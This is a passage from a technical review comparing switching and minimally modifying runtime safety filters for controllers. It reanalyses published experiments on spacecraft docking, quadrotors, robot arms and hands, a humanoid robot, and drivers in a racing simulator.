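The surveys broadly agree that finding a large safe set is the hard part and that how the filter intervenes is a separate choice. Wabersich and colleagues write that a filter's performance depends directly on the size of the set, and in their pendulum comparison, size affected total deviation more than whether the filter switched. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the surveys were independent, because they share authors. Hobbs and Mote worked on both the tutorial and the docking paper. The 2026 overview shares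 two authors with the paper by Hsu and colleagues and one with the paper by Wabersich and colleagues.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached a similar division in a different way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) narrows 620 papers to 47 works with hard safety guarantees during both training and use, and sorts them by what happens to an unsafe action.

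Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. If the substitute comes from a failsafe controller, this is a switching filter. But the substitute can also be chosen at random from the safe actions, in which case it is neither a fixed backup nor the closest safe action. Action projection outputs the safe action closest to the proposed one, so it is the minimally modifying design, and it includes both barrier and predictive filters. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the controller chooses from a list of separate options.

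Action masking prevents the controller from choosing an unsafe action. Suppose a controller would go left, straight or right with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and left is unsafe. The mask removes left and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it would not apply to the wall example at (-1, 1) with γ = 1, where the safe range is -1 to -0.5. Rescaling without that requirement would turn +1 into -0.5, but it would also turn -0.6, which is already safe, into -0.9.

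Masking differs from both designs because it works inside the controller or redefines what the controller's outputs mean. It also needs a whole set of safe actions, whereas a switching filter only has to check one action. A designer cannot mask a human pilot's choices in this way.

This classification also shows an effect on learning that the four cells omit. Suppose an exploring controller at (-1, 1) picks its acceleration uniformly at random between -1 and 1. A quarter of its proposals are safe. Projection changes the other three quarters to -0.5, and a failsafe controller changes them to -1. Either way, the controller gets most of its experience from a single action. Random replacement instead spreads its experience evenly over the safe range.

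The survey also contains evidence that designers can choose the safe set and the intervention separately. Set-based reachability, which computes all the states a machine might reach, appears under replacement, projection and masking. In two 2022 papers, Selim and colleagues used it once with replacement and once with projection, and tested both methods on a quadrotor and a mobile robot.

### Designs that fit neither side

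Blending and ranking, like random replacement and masking, are hard to classify. A filter that blends the two controllers' actions can output an action that neither controller proposed and that is not the closest safe action. Hobbs and colleagues treat blending as a way to soften a switch. In an early method by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller ranks several actions and the filter carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski and colleagues classify this as replacement, but like projection it takes the controller's preferences into account, using the controller's ranking instead of distance.

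Many minimally modifying filters contain a switch. For example, the barrier filter switches to a backup when its quadratic program has no solution. The predictive filter that Krasowski and colleagues describe follows its previous plan when it cannot find a new one, much as a black-box Simplex system follows its stored sequence.

Hobbs and colleagues exclude reference governors from runtime assurance. A reference governor changes the controller's goal without directly changing its actions. In the wall example, it might tell the controller to aim for a point farther from the wall. This helps only if the controller reliably pursues its goal, and an unverified controller can't be assumed to do so.

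### Different names for the same parts

The table translates the surveys' main terms.

| Survey | Switching filter | Minimally modifying filter | Constraint set | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Simplex | Active set invariance filter | Constraint or allowable set | Backup controller |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Switching-based | Optimization-based | Allowable set | Backup controller |
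| Hsu and colleagues | Switch-type intervention | Optimization-type intervention | Constraint set | Fallback policy |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Replacement by a failsafe controller | Action projection | Set of safe states | Failsafe controller |

The word "safe" in the last row is easy to misread. Krasowski and colleagues call a state "safe" if it meets the safety specification at that moment, so a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away would count as safe. They call the smaller set of states that their check can verify "provably safe".

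Hobbs and colleagues also use different names for backup controllers with different purposes. A "recovery controller" handles an emergency and returns control as soon as possible, as the F-16's does. A "reversionary controller" takes over the rest of the task, usually with lower performance, so it must be able to do the whole task rather than just one manoeuvre.

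## Simulation experiments that compare the designs side by side

An experiment must run every combination of intervention and safe set on the same machine to separate their effects. Dunlap and colleagues did this in a simulation of spacecraft docking.

### Docking a spacecraft under four filters

One spacecraft, the deputy, approaches another, the chief, which circles the Earth and does not manoeuvre. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are a linear model of the deputy's motion relative to the chief, accurate as long as the two craft are much closer to each other than to the Earth. The state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The action is the thrust along three axes, up to 1 newton each. The deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms, so full thrust along one axis changes its velocity by 0.083 m/s every second.

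The deputy must obey two rules. Its velocity along any axis may not exceed 10 m/s, and its total speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041·distance,

in metres and seconds. The limit is 4.3 m/s at one kilometre and 0.61 m/s at 100 metres.

The primary controller is a conventional linear one that steers the spacecraft toward the chief and ignores both rules. The spacecraft starts 9.85 kilometres from the chief at 0.87 m/s, and the simulation advances in one-second steps. The explicit filters use the two rules directly as their safe set. The implicit filters simulate five seconds of flight under a backup controller that steers toward a fuel-free parking orbit around the chief.

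The rules can serve as the safe set only if the thrusters can always keep the deputy within them. To prove that they can, Dunlap and colleagues compare a thrust in newtons with a required acceleration, but they leave out the mass. With the mass included, their condition requires 0.286 m/s², and each thruster provides only 0.083 m/s². The conclusion still holds because the condition assumes a speed of 41 m/s, which the axis limits rule out. The highest permitted speed is 17.3 m/s, when the deputy moves equally fast along all three axes. At that speed, the required deceleration is less than 0.08 m/s², and the three thrusters together provide 0.14 m/s².

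All four filters kept the deputy within both rules. The table gives their computing times, averaged over 100 simulations and divided by the fastest.

| Filter | Relative time | Standard deviation | Behaviour near the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | 0.03 | Follows the limit |
| Explicit barrier | 3.25 | 0.13 | Intervenes early and never reaches the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | 1.05 | Chatters |
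| Implicit barrier | 13.33 | 0.52 | Looks the same as the explicit barrier filter |

The choice of intervention and the choice of safe set affect computing time almost independently. Replacing the switch with a quadratic program adds 2.25 units of time when the safe set is explicit and 2.02 when it is implicit. Replacing the formula for the safe set with a simulation adds about 10 units under either intervention. Deriving a formula therefore saves far more time than giving up the quadratic program. The simulation covered only five steps, and a longer one would take more time.

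Five seconds is also too short for the usual safety proof, which requires the simulated run to reach the known safe region, here the parking orbits. In five seconds at full thrust, the deputy can change its velocity along an axis by only about 0.4 m/s, so a craft heading for the chief at 10 m/s is still far from a parking orbit. The implicit filters worked anyway because every state that obeys the rules in this problem is safe, which is not true of most machines that need an implicit filter.

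The chattering result also needs careful interpretation, because the two switching filters had different backup controllers. The implicit filter switched to the parking-orbit controller, while the explicit filter applied whatever thrust would hold the deputy exactly on the limit it was about to break. For a velocity limit on one axis, that thrust is the smallest correction that satisfies the limit, so the explicit "switch" behaved much like a minimally modifying filter that acts only at the last moment. The implicit filter, which chattered, was therefore the experiment's only hard switch of the usual kind.

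Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where processing power is scarce. They recommend barrier filters for physical tests and operations because these filters interfere less and handle several constraints better. The timings support the first recommendation. The explicit switching filter gives slight support for the second, since it needed a ranking of the rules in case the deputy was about to break more than one. But the paper has no measure of total interference. The behaviour in the table comes from one starting state, and the simulation had no sensor noise or disturbances.

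### The same four filters at the wall

Hobbs and colleagues ran all four combinations in the vehicle-and-wall simulation mentioned earlier, in which the vehicle starts from rest at 1.75 units. Both switching filters used full braking as their backup, and they behaved almost identically. The two barrier filters also behaved much like each other. This is consistent with the explanation that the two switching filters in the docking simulation differed because of their backups.

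All four filters let the vehicle use a similar range of positions and velocities. The switching filters went from full throttle to full braking in one step, while the barrier filters reduced the acceleration gradually. Hobbs and colleagues call the barrier filters "slightly more conservative", but the degree depends on the function α, as the earlier calculation from the same start showed.

The plot for the implicit switching filter shows a simulated backup run going through the wall. This run would have followed the 14th throttle step, which the filter rejects, so it is not a failure of the filter.

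### Training a controller behind a filter

The primary controllers in the experiments so far were fixed. A learned controller can adapt to its filter if the filter is active during training. The filter then keeps early mistakes from causing accidents, but the controller may come to rely on the filter and behave badly without it.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 neural-network controllers, called agents, with ten in each configuration. An ablation study removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. The researchers tested each agent in 100 runs with the filter on and 100 with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The two docking tasks used all four filters, while the pendulum task used only an implicit switch.

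In the docking tasks, the deputy starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from the chief and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. Docking adds 1 point to the score, and closing the distance adds about 1.3. Crashing, leaving the area or running out of time subtracts 1 point. Each intervention by the filter subtracts 0.001, and each step above the speed limit subtracts at least 0.1. The test scores include all of these, but the last two penalties applied during training only in some configurations.

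The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with agents that were penalised for interventions during training. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from actions chosen by the agent's current policy. The return is the average total score, and the last two columns are averages per run.

| Filter in training | Return, on / off | Docked, on / off | Interventions, on | Violations, off |
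|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 2.08 / 2.06 | 88% / 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit barrier | 1.83 / -15.31 | 93% / 80% | 199 | 153 |
| Implicit switching | 1.82 / -17.99 | 73% / 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Implicit barrier | 1.99 / -15.88 | 95% / 77% | 205 | 156 |

Agents trained behind the explicit switching filter learned to keep to the speed limit themselves, while the others approached too fast and relied on the filter to slow them down. With the filter off, many of these agents still docked, but they broke the limit about 150 times per run, which accounts for most of the drop in return.

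Agents may have relied on the filter simply because doing so increased their reward. With their filters on, the agents trained behind barrier filters docked in just over 500 steps on average, against about 710 for those trained behind the explicit switch. Two hundred interventions reduced their reward by 0.2 points, which is small compared with the reward for docking. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ablation study as showing that agents become dependent unless the reward discourages it, for example by penalising interventions. In this task, a penalty of 0.001 per intervention did not prevent dependence on three of the four filters.

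Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit switching is the best filter to train with. They reason that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more freely and gathers more varied experience. Agents trained with barrier filters first succeeded sooner, but earned lower returns once the filter was off.

The results in three dimensions are less clear-cut. Agents trained behind either switching filter broke the limit only about once per run when run without it, while those trained behind the explicit barrier filter broke it about six times. Dependence is therefore not limited to barrier filters, and an implicit switch can produce it in one task but not another. Agents trained behind the implicit barrier filter never improved, probably because the filter was too restrictive as configured. When Hamilton and colleagues put it in front of agents that had trained without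 any filter or penalty, it intervened at every step, and the docking rate fell from 26 to 3 per cent.

#### What the scores suggest about the explicit switch

The published returns suggest another possible reason for the explicit switch's good result. In two dimensions, agents that trained behind it without any penalty docked in 85 per cent of their test runs with the filter on, but their average return was -22.5. Only the speeding penalty is large enough to produce a return that low. The shortfall is about 24 points over 242 interventions, or 0.1 per intervention, which is the penalty for going very slightly over the speed limit. The filter seems to have held the deputy at the limit and let it drift slightly above at nearly every intervention.

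The implicit switching filter did not have this problem in two dimensions. Agents trained behind it without a penalty scored 2.02 with the filter on, which is too high to include speeding penalties. If the speeding penalty also applied during training, an intervention by the explicit switch reduced agents' reward about a hundred times as much as one by the implicit switch, giving them a much stronger reason to avoid it. The three-dimensional results fit this explanation. The unpenalised agents behind the implicit switch scored -33.3 with the filter on, so they were speeding too, and the penalised agents learned to do without the filter.

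This is an inference from averages, and rerunning the experiments with equal penalties would show whether it is correct. If it is, the study compared penalties as much as filters, and some of the filters did not strictly enforce the speed limit during training.

#### Interventions, noise and recorded actions

Agents trained without a filter but penalized for speeding give a cleaner comparison. In two dimensions, they broke the speed limit only about once per run. When Hamilton and colleagues turned the filters on for testing, each switching filter intervened about once per run or less, while each barrier filter intervened more than 130 times. The barrier filters' corrections were small, averaging about a quarter of one thruster's full output, but because these filters intervene early, they made many corrections even to a controller that rarely broke the limit.

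The implicit switch made the largest corrections. For agents trained without a filter or penalty, its average correction in two dimensions was 2.5, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for the other three filters. The explicit switch again made corrections as small as a barrier filter's, so its success in training may not carry over to a switch with a more drastic backup.

The same penalised, unfiltered agents also show roughly how noisy the results are. Hamilton and colleagues report four groups of them for two-dimensional docking, one alongside each filter. The groups should be equivalent because none trained with a filter, but their docking rates without a filter were 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent. Differences of a few points between filters in the table therefore mean little. The gap between one violation per run and 150 is much harder to attribute to chance, though Hamilton and colleagues warn that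 whether an agent becomes dependent varies with the random seed.

A speeding penalty with no filter was consistently among the best ways to train. When training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a filter with a penalty for interventions.

Designers who use a filter must also decide whether the training algorithm records the agent's chosen action or the filter's correction. Hamilton and colleagues tried recording the correction, and with PPO the results were poor. The agents almost never docked in the docking tasks. On the pendulum, the filter kept the pole within its limits for all 200 steps, but the agents lasted only 65 steps on average with the filter off.

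Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives. Another likely cause is that PPO's update assumes the agent's own policy chose the recorded actions, which is false for the filter's actions. The same method worked well on the pendulum with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. SAC agents rarely docked in any configuration, probably because the rewards had been chosen for PPO, so the docking results are weak evidence of how filters affect SAC.

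*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a filter that improved learning. Its agents choose both an action and how long to wait before the next update, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the runtime override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. A measure of how far the state strayed also roughly doubled on the cart and tripled on the quadrotor. Because the experiment removed the override and the penalty together, it does not show which of them helped. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty alone can produce much of the benefit.

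### One spacecraft, both designs

Some constraints suit one design much better than the other. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) applies both designs to deputy spacecraft that fly around a chief spacecraft to inspect it. A barrier filter enforces eleven constraints. For example, the deputies must not collide, stray more than a kilometre from the chief or point their sensors at the Sun. They must also stay on paths that would remain collision-free for 500 seconds if their thrusters failed.

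The twelfth constraint limits fuel, expressed as a total change in velocity of 20 m/s. A barrier condition would handle this badly because it would restrict thrust more and more as the fuel ran down. With γ = 0.01 per second, for example, the filter would forbid full thrust along even one axis once less than 8.3 m/s remained. A deputy might then be unable to brake for an obstacle even though it still had the fuel to do so.

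They use a latched switch instead. The switch simulates a backup controller that steers the deputy to a parking orbit, and it hands control to that backup while there is still enough fuel to reach the orbit. In a 7,000-second simulation with a deliberately wasteful primary controller, the deputy reached its parking orbit before exceeding the fuel limit and used no fuel after that. The orbit keeps the deputy clear of the chief but does not guarantee all the other constraints. For instance, it might carry the deputy to a place where its sensor faces the Sun, and moving away would take fuel.

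They tested the fuel switch separately, on a single deputy, so the simulation does not show how it would interact with the barrier filter. They gave the barrier filter a harder test, using 2,000 random starting states with five deputies in each. A single filter for all five deputies satisfied every constraint in every run. When each deputy had its own filter and did not know the others' actions, 181 runs failed.

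All the failures involved a rule that no deputy may be where pointing its sensor at another deputy would also point the sensor at the Sun. Each filter relied on the other deputies moving out of the way at full acceleration, but other constraints sometimes prevented this. Without the sensor rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every run. The failures are a practical example of conflicting barrier constraints. The primary controllers proposed no thrust in these runs, so the test covers many starting positions but not hostile or faulty commands.

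The later space programme that Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe kept this division, using barrier constraints for most rules and a switch for those that do not fit that form, such as the one on fuel. Its engineers also timed the software on the kind of processors that spacecraft carry. The trained networks and most of the filter configurations took well under 2 milliseconds in the worst case, and the control system needs an update only every 100 milliseconds. A quadratic program takes about three times as long as a simple switch, but on a spacecraft like this it still finishes well within that interval.

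## Experiments on robots and drones

Tests on physical robots involve sensor noise, delays and model errors that many simulations leave out. Most hardware experiments compare one filter with no filter, which shows whether that filter works but not whether the other design would have done better. Some filters have a safety proof that holds as long as the model's error stays within a stated bound, but for filters that learn what is safe from camera images, the only evidence of safety comes from trials.

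### A drone that chatters without a switch

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the one-step and multi-step predictive filters described earlier on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The primary controller's target path swung 1.5 metres to either side of the starting point every ten seconds. The safety rules allowed only 0.75 metres to either side and a velocity of 0.5 metres per second, so the controller kept pushing the drone towards its limits. Each action was a target position, which the drone's built-in controller then tracked.

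They measured chattering by how much the action changed between updates:

rate of change = √(sum of |u_k - u_(k-1)|²) / Δt,

where u_k is the action at update k and Δt is the time between updates. Two further measures describe the corrections: their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single correction. The last column in the table counts the updates at which the correction was at least 10 per cent of the size of the action applied. All figures are means over five flights, each with 497 updates.

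| Filter | Rate of change | Overall correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Updates corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | - | - | - |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One-step, penalising changes in the action | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two-step | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five-step | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten-step | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

The one-step filter raised the rate of change almost twelvefold, even though it has no backup controller to switch to. With this filter, the drone swung back and forth near the limits by 16.3 centimetres on average, compared with 3.6 centimetres with the ten-step filter. The ten-step filter corrected the controller more than twice as often, but its typical correction was about 15 centimetres instead of 34.

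The rates of change are hard to interpret on their own. A target position that moves at least 1.5 metres every five seconds should score more than 6 by the definition above, but the unfiltered flights scored 2.59. If the researchers measured every flight the same way, the comparison between filters is still valid.

The filters' formal guarantee depends on a bound on the model's error. For the drone, the researchers set this bound to the largest error they had seen in test flights, which was about 30 times the bound in their simulations. This made the filters conservative, so the drone stayed well short of the position limits. However, it still chattered at the edge of the smaller region that could be proven safe with the filter.

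The drone's primary controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design computed from a linear model. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested learned controllers, trained with PPO and SAC, only on the simulated cart and pole. They ran each controller from ten starting states, chosen because the unfiltered controller violated the constraints at least five times from there and the one-step filter prevented those violations. Choosing states where the filter succeeds suits a study of chattering, but the results therefore cannot show how often the filter fails. The experiments show that minimal modification can chatter badly, but without a switching filter to compare against, they cannot show whether minimal modification chatters more or less than switching.

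### Drones with a proof that allows for disturbances

Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, used two quadrotors to show that a barrier filter can also provide a safety guarantee on real drones. An unsafe controller directed both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

Their filter is the type that simulates a backup controller and applies a barrier condition to the result. Because disturbances could push the real drones off a single simulated trajectory, the filter computes a box that contains every state the drones could reach under the backup controller, given a known range of disturbances. It gets this box from one simulation of a system with twice as many variables and no disturbances. Half of the variables give the lower limits of the box and the other half give the upper limits.

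The safety condition requires the whole box to fit inside a known safe region at some moment within the horizon. The researchers chose a safe region whose margin h is lowest at one of the box's corners, so the filter needs to check only the 256 corners that eight state variables produce. It combines the corner values with the same smooth minimum that Kamaldar discusses for merging constraints. The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so using it can only make the check stricter.

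Small computers on board the drones computed the box in less than five milliseconds and solved the optimisation problem in less than one millisecond, which allowed 100 updates a second. The guarantee holds for disturbances within the assumed range, which the researchers used to account for effects their model left out. If the optimisation problem has no solution, the filter switches to the backup controller. Llanes and colleagues did not test a filter that only switches.

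*Ensuring Quadrotor Safety Through Geofencing with Run Time Assurance*, an undergraduate honours thesis, applies both designs to quadcopters. It uses a Simplex switch and an optimisation-based barrier filter to keep them inside an invisible cube, and compares the two on different missions. Each flight direction has its own barrier function, which keeps the formulas simple. But a quadcopter moves in every direction with the same four motors, so the conditions these functions impose can conflict. The quadcopters are simulated, so the comparison does not test either design against real wind or sensor errors.

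### Why a score learned for switching makes a poor barrier

Both drone filters need equations of motion and a rule written in terms of the machine's state, but neither exists for a robot that must pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) addresses this task with filters that learn from camera images. A neural network compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network, the world model, predicts how an action will change it. People label images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a margin function learns to separate the two. Reinforcement learning then produces a score Q(z, a), which estimates how safe the robot can remain if it takes action a in latent state z and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

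Earlier filters of this kind switched to a learned safety policy whenever the score of the proposed action fell below a threshold. The obvious way to make them gentler is to use the same score in a barrier condition:

Q(z, a) ≥ α·Q(z, safest action), with α between 0 and 1.

An action passes if it keeps at least a fraction α of the best available score. This is the discrete-time barrier condition from earlier with α in place of 1 - c. (The real filter also subtracts a small safety margin from both scores.)

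The wall example shows why this fails with a score trained on yes-or-no labels. Suppose the score is +1 for every action after which the vehicle can still stop and -1 for every other action. With α = 0.9, full throttle passes whenever the vehicle could still stop afterwards. The barrier condition is then equivalent to the switching filter's test, so it doesn't limit the throttle until the last moment. A barrier filter needs a score that falls gradually as the danger grows, not just the correct sign, which is enough for switching.

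Nakamura and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let L_m be the steepest slope of the margin function and L_V the steepest slope of the resulting safety value. Let L_f be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states, and let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ·L_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_m · max{1, (1 - γ)/(1 - γ·L_f)}.

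They conclude that a smooth safety value requires a smooth margin function, but the theorem is an upper bound, so it proves only that a smooth margin is enough. Its condition is also strict, because with γ = 0.995, the value they used in training, nearby states may move apart by at most about 0.5 per cent per step. They acknowledge that learned latent states may not meet the theorem's assumptions and that contact between objects can weaken the bound.

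The second problem is that the training data consists mostly of the safety policy's own actions, so the score is accurate for those but may be less accurate for others. A barrier filter has to score actions close to what the primary controller proposes, such as dragging the bag across the table, which the safety policy would rarely take.

LatentCBF changes the training in two ways. It penalizes the slope of the margin function so that the function varies gradually between safe and failed examples, which requires no extra labels. It also has half of the practice runs follow the primary controller instead of the safety policy. While the robot works, the filter samples up to 7,600 candidate actions, discards those that fail the barrier condition and picks the remaining one closest to the primary controller's proposed action. This takes about 10 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. If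 no candidate passes, the safety policy takes over.

The method's first test used a simulated car that steers between two obstacles using images. Over 100 runs, the car avoided a collision 41 per cent of the time without a filter and every time with either a switch or a barrier filter, both trained with the slope penalty. When the barrier filter intervened, its average correction was 1.1, which is 45 per cent smaller than the switch's 2.0. The gap is partly due to the slope penalty, which made the switch rougher. A switch trained without the penalty averaged 1.5, but was safe in only 97 per cent of runs. These averages leave out how often each filter intervened, so they do not measure total interference.

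### Picking up an open bag of sweets

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of small sweets. The primary controller was a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates actions by gradually refining random noise. It learned from 215 human demonstrations, which deliberately included safe grasps at the open end of the bag and unsafe grasps at the closed end. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials with each filter from each of three starting positions. The controller acted unsafely from one position, safely from another and inconsistently from the third.

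| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely: unsafe start | Safe start | Mixed start | All starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Switch | 0% | 62% | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Barrier, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

This experiment compares the two designs directly on hardware, and the comparison is fair because the switch and LatentCBF used the same learned score. With the switch, the robot stalled instead of spilling, because the safety policy had learned only to avoid spills and could do that reliably by not lifting the bag. LatentCBF removed the unsafe part of each action and kept the rest, which often guided the gripper to a safer grasp.

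LatentCBF completed 48 of the 60 lifts, and the switch completed 23. The size of this gap depends on the starting positions chosen. The two filters did equally well where the controller already acted safely, so a better controller would narrow the gap. Without the slope penalty, the barrier filter did no better overall than a switch, so minimal modification helped on this task only when the score was smooth enough to guide it.

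None of the filters has a formal guarantee, because the latent state, the world model and the score are all learned approximations. No filter spilled the sweets in its 60 trials, but a filter that spills them in 5 per cent of attempts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. In a separate test where the arm followed a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version of LatentCBF trained without the primary controller's actions moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20 per cent of trials. LatentCBF also stalled in 60 per cent of trials from the mixed start. In those trials, it sometimes steered the robot into positions unlike any in the demonstrations, from which the diffusion policy could not continue.

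### Small corrections in a robot hand

A filter can also avoid hard switches without searching for the closest safe action. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, train a network that adds a correction δ to every action of a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand turns and moves an object into one requested position after another, and the filter's task is to prevent drops. At each step before a drop, the filter earns

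1 / (1 + w·|δ|²/16).

The filter earns 1 point when it leaves the action unchanged. With w = 0.5, a correction of 0.1 at every joint earns 0.995, and a correction of 1, half the full range of the action, earns 0.67. Dropping the object ends the run, so the filter earns no further reward. It therefore learns to correct actions when doing so prolongs the grip. An operator can change w without retraining, and a larger w keeps the hand closer to the primary controller's actions.

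This design favours small corrections, but it does not quite fit the definition of a minimally modifying filter because it has no set of permitted actions and may alter a proposed action that is already safe. It also has no formal guarantee.

Chuang and colleagues compared it in simulation with a switch and with a barrier-style filter like LatentCBF, using a rubber duck as the object. Each filter ran in 1,024 simulated hands, with 50 goals per hand. The percentages for the barrier-style filter in the table are the share of the best safety score that an action had to keep.

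| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Mean time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Barrier-style, 90% | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Barrier-style, 95% | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Switch | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The switch reached the fewest goals and barely reduced drops. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in a grasp that looks stable can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A switch must detect the danger before it acts, whereas the learned correction adjusts the grip continuously. The table is weaker evidence than the bag experiment about the effect of the intervention method alone, because the switch used a more pessimistic estimate of safety than the two barrier-style methods, and the learned correction was trained with a different algorithm.

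The experiments on the real hand tested only the learned correction, comparing runs with it on and off. They covered four objects and six wrist orientations, with 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours of operation in total. One version of the controller tracked the object with motion capture, and another used a depth camera on the wrist. Each table row covers 1,200 goals.

| Tracking | Filter | Goals reached | Drops | Mean time to first drop |
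|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Off | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | On | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera | Off | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
| Wrist camera | On | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

The filter prevented many drops, but the robot reached a few fewer goals. It helped least with a wineglass seen through the wrist camera, reducing drops only from 51 to 40. The camera version's estimates of the glass's position were sometimes far off, and a filter that relies on the same images can make the same mistake. Running the filter added 0.6 milliseconds to each decision with motion capture and 1.7 with the camera.

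The filter did not help in every new situation. When the arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated an object, the filter raised the number of runs without a drop from 32 to 38 out of 40. But when the hand had to pick up a toy duck and set it upright, successes fell from 7 to 3 out of 10 with the filter. Neither the controller nor the filter had been trained to pick things up from a table.

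### Rules in plain language

LatentCBF and the hand's filter each learned a single rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests one filter that accepts rules in words, such as "avoid the milk box", on simulated robot arms. The filter samples candidate actions and, among those that score high enough, outputs the one closest to the robot's intended action. The researchers found that this worked better overall than carrying out the safety policy's action directly, but their main results compare filtered robots with unfiltered ones, not the two designs with each other.

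Across 50 scenes, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 per cent in a block-moving task when it worked from images, but task completion fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 per cent. The filter did better at enforcing the order in which the robot picked up three blocks. The order was correct in 80 per cent of runs with the filter and in none without it.

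Poor vision explains only part of this. With exact object positions instead of images, the filter still allowed collisions in 46 per cent of the block-moving runs. Choosing the closest safe action also did not stop the jitter. The primary controller followed a fixed plan, so the robot often shook in front of an obstacle it had no plan to go around.

### A walking robot that keeps the switch

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) uses a learned hard switch on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall. The primary controller steers the robot towards a goal and ignores obstacles. It outputs only a forward velocity, a sideways velocity and a turning rate, which the robot's built-in walking controller converts into joint movements. When the learned score of a command falls below a threshold, a safety policy replaces the command with a different one. The switch never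 acts on the joints directly, so abrupt changes may be easier to tolerate than in a robot hand, though Li did not measure smoothness.

In the real-world tests, the robot had to get past a bin in ten different arrangements. Without a filter, it hit the bin every time. The table shows the results for filters trained in simulation, before and after further training on 157 recordings of a person steering the real robot.

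| Sensors | Collisions before | Collisions after | Goals reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The same switching rule allowed from one to five collisions in ten runs, depending on the sensors. With so few runs, the difference between lidar alone and both sensors could easily be chance. With both sensors, the safety policy was in control about a third of the time. Li's experiments compare sensors, not filter designs, so they don't show whether a minimally modifying filter would have let the robot reach more goals.

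## Studies with human drivers and pilots

Drivers and pilots notice when a filter takes the controls from them, can report how it feels, and adapt to it. A driver who trusts the filter may start braking later, and a pilot who finds it annoying may turn it off. In a racing simulator, drivers preferred small corrections to hard takeovers. But after decades of work with pilots, the developers of the F-16's ground avoidance system chose a hard takeover that occurs at the last moment.

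### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested both designs on volunteers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The volunteers drove a fast car around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower car to overtake. A smooth filter assisted 29 of them, a switching filter assisted another 29, and 25 had no filter. The researchers balanced the groups by driving experience. The average participant had driven a car but never raced.

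Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their assigned filter, if any, and five more without help. Before the ten-minute session, all participants heard only that they might receive AI assistance, so the unassisted group also controlled for placebo effects. When a filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed how it was changing the steering, throttle or brake.

Both filters used the same learned score, Q(x, u), which estimates how safe the car can remain after action u, as LatentCBF's score does. The score is based on a margin, the smaller of the distances to the edge of the track and to the nearest car. V(x) is the best score available in state x.

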